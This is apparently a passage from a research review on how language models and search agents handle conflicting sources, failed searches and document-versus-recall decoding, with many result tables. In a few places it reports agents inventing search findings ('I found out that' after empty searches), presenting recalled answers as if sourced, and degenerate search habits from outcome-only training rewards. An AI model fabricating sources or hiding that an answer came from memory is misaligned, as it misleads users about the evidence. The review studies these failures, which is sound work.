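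The plausibility of the error mattered much more. Luo and colleagues had the five models rate each false document from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (already true). The models flagged nearly all of the documents at the bottom of the scale but only about a quarter of those at the top. Readers could probably have caught many of the absurd errors themselves, so they most need warnings about the plausible ones. None of these tests included an instruction to report conflicts, so they don't show how much more often the models would report them if a developer asked.

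## What do models do when the sources disagree with one another?

OpenAI's default prompt for research work includes an instruction to "resolve contradictions" between sources, but the right way to do that depends on why they disagree. If they disagree only because one page is older, the model should use the newer one. If experts are divided, it should report the division. In tests, models often detected a disagreement when asked directly but mentioned it much less often in an answer or report. Instructions to mention it helped a lot in some tests and hardly at all in others.

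### Why sources disagree

For *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 queries that were likely to bring up conflicting pages, and ran most of them through Google Search. Two expert annotators read the results for each query and decided whether the results disagreed and why, and a third reviewed their decision. The researchers also defined how a model should respond in each situation.

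| Reason | Example | Right response | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source is out of date | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? Pages give 35, 37 and 38 | Give the latest figure, with or without the older ones | 62 |
| Sources answer different readings of the question | Who has the biggest airport? Saudi Arabia by area, Atlanta by passengers | Give both and explain what each measures, without presenting a dispute | 115 |
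| Opinion or research is divided | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Summarise each side neutrally | 115 |
| A source is wrong | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One page gives the date it ended | Give the right date and disregard that page | 5 |
| There is no real conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? "10th April 1912" and "April 1912" | Answer directly | 161 |

To tell whether answers differed because the question could be read in several ways or because opinion was divided, the annotators asked whether one person could reasonably agree with all of them. They needed long extracts to decide. For "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets on Google's results page gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which looked like a contradiction. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a car. An agent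 that reads only snippets will therefore mistake compatible answers like these for conflicts.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 guide has a rule to state every conflict and attribute each side. Such a rule suits questions on which opinion is divided, but not the *Prison Break* question. Cattan and colleagues wanted only the correct date there, and they marked a response wrong for giving both dates as if they were compatible. They found just five conflicts caused by a plain error in a source, probably because search engines rank unreliable pages lower.

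### Noticing a disagreement

*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) contains 253 questions based on contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had flagged, each with two passages that give different answers. One pair disagreed on whether two or three monks know the recipe for Chartreuse liqueur. In 36% of cases the conflict was implicit. For example, one passage gave the number of people who survived the sinking of the *Lusitania*, while the other gave only the number aboard (1,959) and the number who died (1,195), so the reader had to subtract to see the conflict.

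The researchers judged five models' responses to 48 of the questions by hand. When asked to identify any contradiction, GPT-4 found and reasonably explained about 88% of them, and Llama-3-70B about 77%. The researchers then edited the passages to agree and asked again. GPT-4 recognised only 44% of these pairs as consistent and Llama-3-70B only 48%, and both models made up a conflict for the rest.

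False alarms on that scale would make the warnings nearly useless. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* found contradictory evidence for 25% of unambiguous questions. At that rate, GPT-4 would raise about 22 correct warnings per 100 questions (0.88 × 25) and 42 false ones (0.56 × 75), so about two thirds of its warnings would be wrong. The sample is small and the models are old, but a high detection rate means little unless the test also measures false alarms on sources that agree.

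Working out why sources disagree is harder than noticing that they do. Cattan and colleagues gave five models definitions and examples of their conflict categories, and the models chose the right category 53% to 65% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. Always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

A model may represent a conflict internally even when it doesn't mention it. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* reports that simple classifiers could usually predict from Llama-3.1-8B's activations whether its sources conflicted, with an AUROC above 0.85 for most types of conflict. As with other probes, these classifiers may have relied partly on differences in wording.

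### Reporting both sides

Hou and colleagues also had the models answer the questions from the two contradictory passages, once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction to take conflicting information into account. A response counted as correct only if it gave both answers, made clear that they conflicted, and did not favour either. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Model | Plain prompt | Told to consider conflicts |
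|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.1 | 20.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.2 | 14.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.2 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 10.4 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4 | 6.3 | 10.4 |

The instruction helped mainly with obvious contradictions. Llama-3-70B rose from 13.3% to 60.0% on those, but only from 5.9% to 17.6% on implicit ones. GPT-4 improved by two questions out of 48, although it had detected most of the same conflicts when that was its only task. However, the marking was strict, and a response that gave both answers and then preferred one counted as only partially correct, even though it revealed the disagreement.

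Cattan and colleagues compared four prompts. The plain prompt asked for an answer with citations. The two-step prompt had the model name the type of conflict and then answer in a second call, and the one-step prompt asked for both in a single call. The last prompt gave the model the annotators' label for the conflict type. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human judges 89% of the time, judged whether each response handled the conflict correctly. The table gives the percentages for the same model with its reasoning mode on, so the model was in effect grading its own answers.

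| Situation | Plain | Two-step | One-step | Type given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 71.0 | 90.1 |
| Different readings | 83.3 | 83.3 | 78.1 | 94.7 |
| Out of date or wrong | 74.2 | 75.8 | 78.8 | 80.3 |
| Divided opinion | 36.2 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 87.9 |

With the plain prompt, the model usually took one side on divided questions or leaned heavily towards one. The two-step prompt, which has the model name the type of conflict first, doubled its score on these questions, and they account for all of that prompt's overall gain. The score fell slightly on questions without a conflict because the model sometimes invented a complication. Across all the models tested, the two-step prompt raised the average score by 9 points and providing the correct label raised it by 24, so much of the remaining difficulty lies in identifying the type of conflict.

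Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, tested newer models and found almost no benefit from instructions. They had GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B write three-paragraph reports from pages that disagreed. They then split each report into separate claims and measured the share that at least one page supported and at least one contradicted, where a lower share is better. Advice to hedge and acknowledge conflicts lowered the share from 51.3% to 50.4% for GPT-5.4-Mini, and detailed rules on attribution lowered it to 50.2%. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised it from 53.9% to 55.8%.

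The measure may miss an improvement. If a report states that one page recommends a treatment and another advises against it, the software may split this into two claims, each of which some page contradicts. A well-attributed report would then score badly, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Liu and colleagues also set a different task. They took their contentious questions from a dataset that Cattan and colleagues also used, but replaced each question with a request for a report on its main subject, so the model could write about infinite scrolling without being asked whether it is good web design.

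### Conflicts in a large pile of documents

In all these tests, the model was given the conflicting passages, whereas an agent has to find them first. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 numerical conflicts in the documents for 11 legal due-diligence tasks by changing a figure in some files but not others. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 then wrote reports on potential problems. The prompt did not mention the conflicts. Each model either worked alone, could delegate to other agents, or had to delegate all the reading. Spending was about the same in each case.

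| Arrangement | Both figures read | Both reached the lead agent | Conflict flagged in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Delegation optional | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Delegation required | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

A single agent read both sides of about three times as many conflicts as it flagged. The size of this gap differed sharply between models. GPT-5.6 Luna read both figures in 69.9% of cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 21.2%, but each flagged 15.8%. Haiku may be better at comparing what it reads, or the few pairs it found may have been the most prominent.

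When delegation was compulsory, the agents read more but reported less. Each worker saw only its share of the files, where a revenue figure looks unremarkable, and often left the figure out of its summary. Even when both figures reached the lead agent, it flagged only 17.1% of conflicts if they came from different workers, compared with 72.2% if one worker had supplied both. The gap may arise because a worker that sees both figures can point out the mismatch itself.

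### Choosing the right source

Some disagreements disappear if the model checks what each passage is about. In *MisleadQA*, described earlier, Wang, Chu and colleagues compared true passages about the wrong time, place or entity with false passages that gave the same wrong answer. For the minimum-wage question, the true passage might give California's figure for 2016 instead of 2015. The next table shows how often the six open models switched to that wrong answer on questions they had answered correctly without a document. The researchers did not tell the models how to use the passages.

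| Passages supplied | Wrong answer chosen |
|---|---|
| True but inapplicable, alone | 29.3% |
| False, alone | 75.4% |
| Correct and inapplicable, in either order | 0.9% |
| Correct first, then false | 3.9% |
| False first, then correct | 38.1% |

An inapplicable passage did almost no harm when the correct one was also present. It is more dangerous when it is the only search result, because there is no conflicting passage to prompt the model to check it. Recognising the mismatch helped, but even when models correctly judged in a separate question that a passage did not apply, they gave its answer 20.3% of the time if it was the only passage. OLMo-2-13B raised that average considerably, as it was much easier to mislead than the other five models.

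The order of the passages mattered most when some were false. Search systems usually put the best match first, so a false page that ranks highly could outweigh a correct one below it. The passages came after the question in these prompts, so the models may have favoured the first passage because it was first or because it was closest to the question. The study of six conflict types above also found a preference for the first source in all seven models it tested, including GPT-5. Hou and colleagues found no effect when they swapped their two passages. But most of the responses they saw gave only one answer, and they counted these as partially correct whichever answer it was, so their scores would not have shown a switch from one answer to the other.

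As reported earlier, telling the *MisleadQA* models to use only applicable passages, and to abstain over conflicts, mainly made them abstain more.

Stronger models also make many mistakes. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, GPT-5 picked the right answer in 68.0% of conflicts about time, 61.5% of those involving misinformation, and 43.6% of those in which one source contained bad reasoning, such as a diagnosis based on a misapplied rule of thumb. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 61.9%, 54.6% and 44.3%. Some of the false passages were harder to spot than most errors on the web because GPT-5 had written them to imitate research abstracts, including invented experiments.

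Agents may also prefer a page that states an answer outright. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave research agents two sets of records from which they could work out the right answer, plus one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong one. The agents did not consistently go back to the records when a stated answer was available.

### Having copies of the model argue

A model may need to keep some conflicting answers and reject others. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions that test this. One asks when Michael Jordan was born. Some documents give 1963, for the basketball player, and another gives 1956, for a professor of the same name. A third date, 1998, comes from a document the researchers altered. Each question has one to three right answers, and each answer has one to three supporting documents. Each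 question also comes with up to two false documents and up to two irrelevant ones. A response passes only if it includes every right answer and no false one.

They also proposed a debate among copies of the same model:

1. Each copy reads one document and answers from it alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation.
3. The first copies read this and either defend or revise their answers.
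4. The process repeats until nobody changes an answer, or for at most three rounds.

The table compares the debate with putting all the documents in one prompt. FaithEval includes false documents, but each question has one right answer. AmbigDocs has no planted errors, and its questions have several right answers. The figures are percentages of questions passed, first without the debate and then with it.

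| Model | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.3 → 43.1 | 54.2 → 58.2 | 32.6 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5 → 57.7 | 41.2 → 52.7 | 20.6 → 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 → 38.5 | 51.5 → 63.0 | 25.0 → 28.0 |

The debate helped a great deal when there was only one kind of problem, but much less when there were both. It also takes many more calls to the model. RAMDocs has about 5.5 documents per question, so each round takes about 6.5 calls, and three rounds take about 20 instead of one. Every method scored lower with more false documents. When each right answer had one supporting document, adding up to three false ones cut the single prompt's score by 46% and lowered the debate's score too.

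RAMDocs measures whether a model chooses the right answers, not whether it explains the disagreement. An answer of "1963 and 1956" would pass even if it didn't say who was born in which year, while a response that mentioned 1998 to warn the reader about it might fail. The order of the documents may also inflate the scores. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that a correct document comes first in 476 of the 500 sets, which helps any model that favours the first source.

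Telling a model exactly which of its claims are in dispute also helps it choose, and takes fewer resources. Liu and colleagues had four models answer multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, using ten search results each. A general instruction to weigh the evidence raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.9 points. Listing the conflicts found in the model's first answer and asking it to try again raised accuracy by 1.0 to 4.1 points over the original prompt. The second attempt occasionally turned a right answer into a wrong one. One model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several pages listed chewing as illegal too.

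### When to pick a winner and when to present both

Readers usually want an answer, and often the model can give one. If pages written in different years disagree about how many countries recognise same-sex marriage, presenting them as a debate doesn't help someone who wants the number. Presenting both sides can also make a carelessly written page look as credible as a good one. Cattan and colleagues examined 40 poor responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that the model frequently hedged on questions that had a clear answer.

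But picking one side hides the evidence that would let a reader catch a mistake. GPT-5 chose wrongly in more than a third of the misinformation cases above, and a reader who saw only its choice would have had no reason to check. A person with diabetes who read only the pages in favour of fasting would miss the warning against it. Sometimes the reader needs to know about the disagreement itself. A lawyer reviewing a company before a purchase wants to know that the company's files contain two different revenue figures, even if the model can guess which one is right.

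Counting pages is a poor way to decide which source is right, because several may have copied the same error. In the *LaunderBench* case, every page traced back to one forum post. Inaccurate pages about chewing gum in Singapore also outnumbered accurate ones.

A model can favor one answer and still mention that another source disagrees. Cattan and colleagues approved an answer to a question about how many people had visited the International Space Station that gave 279 as of March 2024 and then mentioned an older figure of 258 from May 2022. This works when the model can explain the disagreement, as it can here by the dates. When nothing in the sources explains it, the model has little basis for choosing and should give both answers with their sources.

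That policy depends on the model correctly identifying why the sources disagree, which the best model in their test did only 65% of the time. Treating one side of a real debate as outdated is the more serious mistake, because it presents a contested opinion as fact, while treating an outdated figure as one side of a debate only adds an unnecessary qualification. A model that is unsure why its sources disagree should therefore present both.

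## Do models rephrase a search that has failed?

A search agent can only cite or compare sources it has found, and its first query often fails. Prompts therefore tell agents to try other wording before they give up. In one test with such a prompt, the best models found the right document more than 90% of the time after a failed first query, while the weakest found it 12% of the time. Hardly any studies run the same agent with and without the instruction, so it is unclear how much of this success comes from the instruction. When every search fails, some models decline to answer, while others answer from recall or make up a search result.

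### How searches fail

To rephrase a failed query, an agent first has to notice that the query failed, which is easy only in the first of these cases:

- The search returns nothing. This happens mostly with tools that match exact words. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), the search tool returns only pages that contain every word of the query, unless the agent specifies otherwise, so one wrong word can empty the list.
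- The results are irrelevant. Many tools return their best few matches however poor those are. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, point out that the agent then gets no signal that the search has missed.
- The results are old. The new query brings back pages that the agent has already seen.
- The results look adequate but are not. A snippet may name the right company but give a figure for the wrong year.

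Sometimes the agent needs to read the results it already has instead of searching again. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) looked at 617 questions that GPT-5-mini, set to minimal reasoning, had answered without opening any of the results it found. When their software made the model open at least one, its accuracy on those questions rose from 22.5% to 37.4%.

### One failed query and three rewrites

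Suppose a user asks how many jobs Acme, an invented company, cut at its Lyon plant in 2023. The agent searches for "Acme Lyon plant layoffs 2023" and finds nothing useful. It could rewrite the query in three ways.

| Rewrite | New query | What it might find | Word overlap with the first query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Acme Lyon plant redundancies 2023 | Pages that use the British term | 0.67 |
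| Broader scope | Acme layoffs 2023 | A company-wide report with a figure for each site | 0.60 |
| Different angle | Acme works council restructuring agreement | The agreement that lists the lost jobs | 0.11 |

The last column shows word overlap, a measure that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*. It is the number of words two queries share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two. The first query and the synonym version share four of six distinct words, an overlap of 0.67. Liu, Zhu and colleagues count a query as a repeat if its overlap with the previous one is at least 0.85, and as a pivot, or jump to a new angle, if it is below 0.25.

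Each rewrite has a weakness. A synonym helps most with a tool that matches exact words, but one that matches by meaning may return the same pages as before. The broader query may turn up Acme's company-wide total, which the agent could mistake for the Lyon figure. A new angle may lead away from the question. *SoK* (2026), a survey of search agents, calls this last problem semantic drift and warns that an agent without a stopping rule can keep rewriting indefinitely.

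In *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026), the agent searched more than once on 68 of 120 questions and changed the wording every time. On 18 questions, it found the key document only after the first round. In one case, its third search returned an unhelpful passage, so it put the date back into the query and found the right passage on the fourth. But on another question, it did much worse than a system that searched only once, because rewriting the query led it to plausible but wrong evidence.

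### What agents do without being told

In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) recorded what three small open agents did without being prompted to rephrase. The agents were two versions of Search-R1, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and AutoRefine, with 3 billion. The questions came from HotpotQA and two sets of web queries.

Many runs never reached a second query. The smaller Search-R1 model made only 284 searches for about 7,400 HotpotQA questions, while the larger one made about 21,700. In longer runs, the larger model tended to alternate between substantially new queries and ones it had already tried. It added or removed a few words only in the early steps, and it began repeating the immediately preceding query at the third step. Repeating a query is usually pointless because the same search tool will return the same results.

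Pezzuti and colleagues compared these runs with older records of human searches. People usually give up after two or three rewrites, but one of the smaller agent's runs went on for 186 steps. Adding a component that put better matches at the top of the results hardly changed how the agents rewrote their searches. If poor results had prompted the rewrites, we would expect better results to change that pattern.

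Training may explain some of this behaviour. Search-R1's training rewarded correct final answers, regardless of the queries it used. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) reports that some agents trained this way skip searching, repeat the same query, or write search commands that don't work. In runs with these faults, agents found less of the necessary evidence and gave fewer correct answers.

### What agents do when told to try other words

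*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* tests agents that do have a rule for rephrasing searches. They answer 500 questions from a collection of 800 PDF documents, with up to ten rounds per question. Their prompt includes a statement that the answer is definitely in the documents and an instruction to "try different terms (synonyms, abbreviations, rephrasing)" if a search returns nothing.

The paper measures how often an agent eventually found the right document after its first query missed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did so more than 90% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-4.1 Nano 12%. People using the same search tool recovered about as often as the best models (the paper gives both 93% and 97%). But people's first query missed on only 118 questions, compared with 250 to 380 for most agents. Those 118 questions were probably harder on average, so the similar recovery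 rates may understate how well people searched.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* also measures how far each query moved from the last. It converts queries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates

drift = 1 − cosine similarity of two consecutive queries

A drift of 0 means the two queries have the same meaning by this measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5's queries typically drifted by 0.38 and GPT-4.1 Nano's by 0.10, and the systems that changed their queries more were also more accurate. This doesn't prove that larger changes help, because a stronger model may be better at both rewriting queries and reading documents. A query on an unrelated subject would also have a high drift.

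GPT-4.1 Nano gave no answer to 48.2% of the questions, although it had been told in the prompt that the answers were there. This suggests that it often ignored the instruction, but the recovery rates don't directly measure how often a model followed it. The instruction applies only when a search returns nothing, while the recovery rate also covers searches that returned the wrong documents. An agent could follow the instruction and still fail to find the document. Since every run used the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have rephrased just as often without that prompt.

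### New wording, old pages

Even when an agent changes its query, many of the results may be the same. In *ITER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,482 runs by Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent. The first search returned ten new results, but the average number of new results fell to 7.6 in the second search, 6.6 in the third, and 3.9 from the eighth onwards. Of the pages the agent had opened, 54.9% came back in a later search, often as the top result.

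They illustrate the problem with a question about a basketball player from Kobe Bryant's 1996 draft class who returned to his original team and then won consecutive most valuable player awards. The agent first searches for Bryant and then for the wider draft class. It rules out Bryant and Allen Iverson, then adds "point guard" to its query. A search tool that receives only the latest query ranks pages about the rejected players highly again, because those pages still match most of the words.

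An old result can still be useful if the agent never opened it. In a separate set of successful runs, 26.7% of the useful page visits were to pages that an earlier search had returned. But pages the agent has already read take up space in the results that new ones could fill. The researchers therefore trained a search tool that also uses the agent's earlier queries and reasoning. With this tool, Tongyi DeepResearch succeeded on 78.7% of one question set, compared with 72.0% when the tool used only the current query. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, the figures were 49.2% and 45.3%. An instruction to rephrase is therefore of limited use if the search tool keeps returning the same pages.

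A different team, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QREF*, examined the queries themselves. They studied 300 runs by WebSailor-32B, an open agent that usually sends several queries at once, and had GPT-4.1 check each batch for three faults:

- The batch leaves out a detail that the agent already knows is important.
- The queries are too general.
- Several queries ask for the same thing in slightly different words.

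GPT-4.1 found at least one fault in 47% of the 1,992 batches, and it found each fault in more than 20% of them. The 47% includes first attempts, and only the third fault concerns superficial rewording, so the figure doesn't measure how often rephrasing failed.

Runs without a faulty batch reached the right answer 26.8% of the time (11 of 41), compared with 6.2% (16 of 259) for the rest. Question difficulty probably explains some of this gap, since harder questions lead to longer runs with more chances for a fault. But runs that ended in failure already had more faulty batches in the first round, before run length could have an effect. The team also trained a separate model to rewrite the agent's queries and added a filter to remove unhelpful results. Together, these changes raised WebSailor's average score by about a third without retraining the agent. This is better evidence that the wording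 of queries matters, though the filter accounts for some of the gain.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave six open agents the same search tool and compared them on 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions. The table gives the average number of search rounds per question and the share of query changes that counted as pivots or repeats.

| Agent | Correct answers | Search rounds | Pivots | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
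| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 31.8 | 46.6% | 5.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 27.7 | 58.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 12.4 | 44.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 19.3 | 55.9% | 0.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 27.1 | 70.1% | 0.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 10.6 | 47.5% | 0.0% |

Of the six agents, the one that repeated searches most often was the least accurate, and the one that never repeated a search was the most accurate. But repeats were rare, and six agents are too few to establish a trend. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared agents on the same question, those that repeated more were slightly less likely to find a decisive document. This link was no longer clear once they accounted for general differences between the agents, so repetition may be mostly a sign of a weaker agent.

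Pivots to a new angle had no clear relation to success. One question asked for the official bird of a place identified by a list of clues. GLM 5.1 misread a clue, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 tried one US state after another until it reached Idaho, whose bird is the mountain bluebird. But when asked who wrote an article, Kimi jumped between angles for 90 searches without finding the author, while GLM found the answer in 37 searches by keeping one clue fixed and checking the others against it.

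Depending on the agent, between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches returned no relevant documents the agent hadn't already found. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones, probably because an agent that hasn't found the answer keeps searching.

### Does an instruction or a reward make the difference?

Chandradevan and colleagues come closest to testing an instruction to rephrase. They took 557 questions and removed every passage that could answer them from a Wikipedia search index. Agents received one of three responses to each search: the usual list of passages, none of which could now answer the question; a message that the search had found nothing reliable; or the same message plus a suggestion to try a different query or answer "unknown". The table gives the average number of searches for the 300 HotpotQA questions, with a limit of eight.

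| Model | Useless passages | Nothing-found message | Message with suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.38 | 4.12 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 6.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.13 | 5.07 | 5.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.29 | 3.13 | 3.44 |
| Search-R1 | 3.52 | 5.18 | 4.53 |

The suggestion made Sonnet and Opus search slightly more and Qwen3-8B search much less. Qwen abstained on nearly all of these questions, apparently because the suggestion also offered that option. Since the same sentence let models either search again or abstain, the test can't show what a plain instruction to rephrase would do. The test also counts searches without measuring how much the queries changed.

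An instruction about abstaining had a larger effect on Opus. With the useless passages, a system prompt telling it to answer "unknown" if it had no supporting evidence raised its average number of searches from 3.29 to 5.16. It may have searched more because the prompt required evidence for any other answer.

Developers can also build the second attempt into the software. *Novelty-Aware Agentic Retrieval* (Han, 2026) describes a system that searches 100 research papers and has GPT-4o rewrite a query whenever fewer than three papers match well enough. In a test with five narrow queries, GPT-4o rewrote three. One of these then returned enough papers, going from one to six. The other two may have failed because the collection was too small to contain three suitable papers. Han also varied the number of rewrites for three broad queries. The share of relevant papers that appeared in the top five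 results changed little, from 49.3% with one rewrite to 52.7% with two and 49.3% with four.

Another approach is to reward retries during training. *ReZero* (2025) compares two versions of a model, one of which earned an extra reward for searching again. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) gives the reward for *n* retries as

*r* = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹

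provided that the output has the right format, and zero otherwise. If γ were 0.5, one retry would earn 1 point, two would earn 1.5 and three would earn 1.75, so each further retry would be worth less. This formula doesn't require the new query to differ from the old one, though a separate reward for correct answers gives the model a reason to change it.

Accuracy peaked at 46.88% with the retry reward and 25.00% without it. It later fell to 0% in both versions, and did so sooner with the retry reward. The result suggests that rewarding a second attempt can help a model learn to search, but this training was too unstable to produce a reliable agent.

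### When the search stays empty

If no query works, the agent can abstain, answer from recall, or treat the lack of results as evidence that a claim is false. Chandradevan and colleagues measured the first two. The table averages results across their two question sets and shows how each model's answers changed when the nothing-found message replaced the useless passages.

| Model | Abstained | Right answer from recall | Wrong or hedged answer |
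|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% → 94% | 4% → 1% | 82% → 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% → 100% | 5% → 0% | 62% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% → 57% | 12% → 11% | 50% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% → 3% | 32% → 33% | 41% → 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% → 4% | 41% → 45% | 51% → 47% |
| Search-R1 | 0% → 1% | 4% → 5% | 96% → 94% |

The remaining runs mostly ended without an answer. The Qwen3 models nearly always abstained once the tool reported that it had found nothing, much as Llama-3.1-8B usually declined after a tool error in MemToC. Sonnet and Opus mostly answered anyway. Their correct answers must have come from recall, because the researchers had removed every passage that contained them. This helps a user who just wants the answer, but it is a problem for a developer whose system must rely on its documents. Sonnet and Opus abstained more often, 17.3% of the time on average, when the system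 prompt told them to answer "unknown" if they had no evidence.

The test doesn't record whether Sonnet and Opus told the user that their answers came from memory. "The search found nothing, but I recall that it was 1977" and "It was 1977" would both count as correct, though the user would learn only from the first that the search had failed and the year came from memory. A wrong year would count as wrong even if the model had said it was guessing. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) similarly counts a response as an abstention only if the model stops searching and states that the question is unanswerable.

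In 72% of Search-R1's wrong answers after the nothing-found message, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. In one case, the model wrote "I found out that" after four consecutive searches had found nothing. Such reasoning is worse than an unlabelled answer from recall, because anyone who reads it would think a source exists.

Models sometimes fill gaps from the retrieved passages rather than from recall. When the tool returned useless passages, 65% of the models' wrong answers copied words from one of them. Passages on roughly the right subject can therefore be more dangerous than an empty list. A warning doesn't necessarily help. When Chandradevan and colleagues put a low-confidence notice above the passages, Haiku's abstention rate rose by less than two percentage points. The nothing-found message worked much better on Haiku, but this test relied on advance information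 about which questions had no answer in the index. A real tool would not have that information, and would sometimes report that it had found nothing when a good passage was there.

How often a model can answer from recall after a failed search depends on the questions. Many of the questions above concern well-known facts. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested agents on much more obscure questions. On 366 of these, some agents found a decisive document and others did not. The agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

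None of these studies measured how often agents report a lack of results as a negative fact. The questions mostly asked for details such as a name or a date, so "no" was rarely a possible answer. The risk is greater with a question such as whether Acme cut any jobs in Lyon. An agent that searched for "layoffs" and missed every page about "redundancies" could justifiably say "I found no reports of job cuts", but not "Acme did not cut any jobs". To measure this error, a tester could take yes-or-no questions whose answer is yes, remove the supporting pages as Chandradevan and colleagues did, and count how often the agent answers no.

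## What makes compliance more consistent?

If rewording a rule isn't enough, a developer who runs an open model can change how it selects each word or alter its activations. Any developer can also check the finished answer with software. Most changes to the model only make it rely more on the document or more on recall. A few also help it select the correct one, using evidence of how reliable its recall is, but they still depend on a setting for how much weight to give the documents. Software checks catch invented quotations and many unsupported claims, but they miss a recalled claim if the cited source happens to support it.

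### Amplifying the document

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Context-aware decoding, from *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), calculates these probabilities with and without the document and favours words that the document made more likely:

new probability ∝ p_doc × (p_doc / p_recall)^α

Here p_doc is the probability with the document and p_recall is the probability without it. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A larger α gives a stronger push, and an α of 0 changes nothing. With invented figures for the Tokyo document and an α of 1, the formula gives:

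| Next word | Without the document | With the document | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 90% | 60% | 17% |
| Tokyo | 5% | 30% | 75% |
| Anything else | 5% | 10% | 8% |

This suits an instruction to use only the document. But nothing in the formula depends on whether the document is true.

*AdaCAD* (2024) replaces the fixed α with a measure of how much the two sets of probabilities differ, so the method intervenes only when there is a conflict. In the example, α would be about 0.1 at most, and "Paris" would stay ahead.

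Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show that both methods are versions of one formula:

new probability ∝ p_recall^(1 − τ) × p_doc^τ

At a τ of 0, the model uses recall alone. A τ of 1 is ordinary decoding with the document, and higher values give the document more influence than ordinary decoding does. The experiments used base models, which have had no instruction tuning, and facts that each model either reliably knew or reliably got wrong. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B.

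| Method | Recall wrong, document right | Recall right, document wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| Context-aware decoding | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| AdaCAD | 81.3 | 0.8 | 82.3 |
| Adaptive regime routing | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |

Context-aware decoding did badly even when there was no conflict, partly because it damaged the models' output. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early, writing "Alexander" instead of "Alexander Fleming", while Llama-3-8B gave the answer and then kept copying the passage.

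Jiang and colleagues propose adaptive regime routing, which raises τ above 1 when the model is more confident with the document than without it, and otherwise lowers τ below 1. With this method, four models gave the right answer despite a wrong document 16% to 33% of the time, compared with 1% to 5% with ordinary decoding. Three of the four scored 2 to 4 points lower when the document was right and recall was wrong. The method therefore helps models judge, to some extent, when to trust the document, but confidence is an imperfect guide because a clearly worded false document can also make a model confident.

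### Exchanging one error for another

*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested questions where the document conflicted with the model's recall. It counted errors where the model kept its recalled answer separately from errors where the model took a wrong answer from the document. The table gives the percentage of each.

| Question set and method | Kept recalled answer | Took wrong answer from document | Total |
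|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, ordinary prompt | 13.6 | 5.2 | 18.8 |
| MuSiQue, prompt stressing the document | 9.0 | 6.4 | 15.4 |
| MuSiQue, decoding method | 7.3 | 14.3 | 21.6 |
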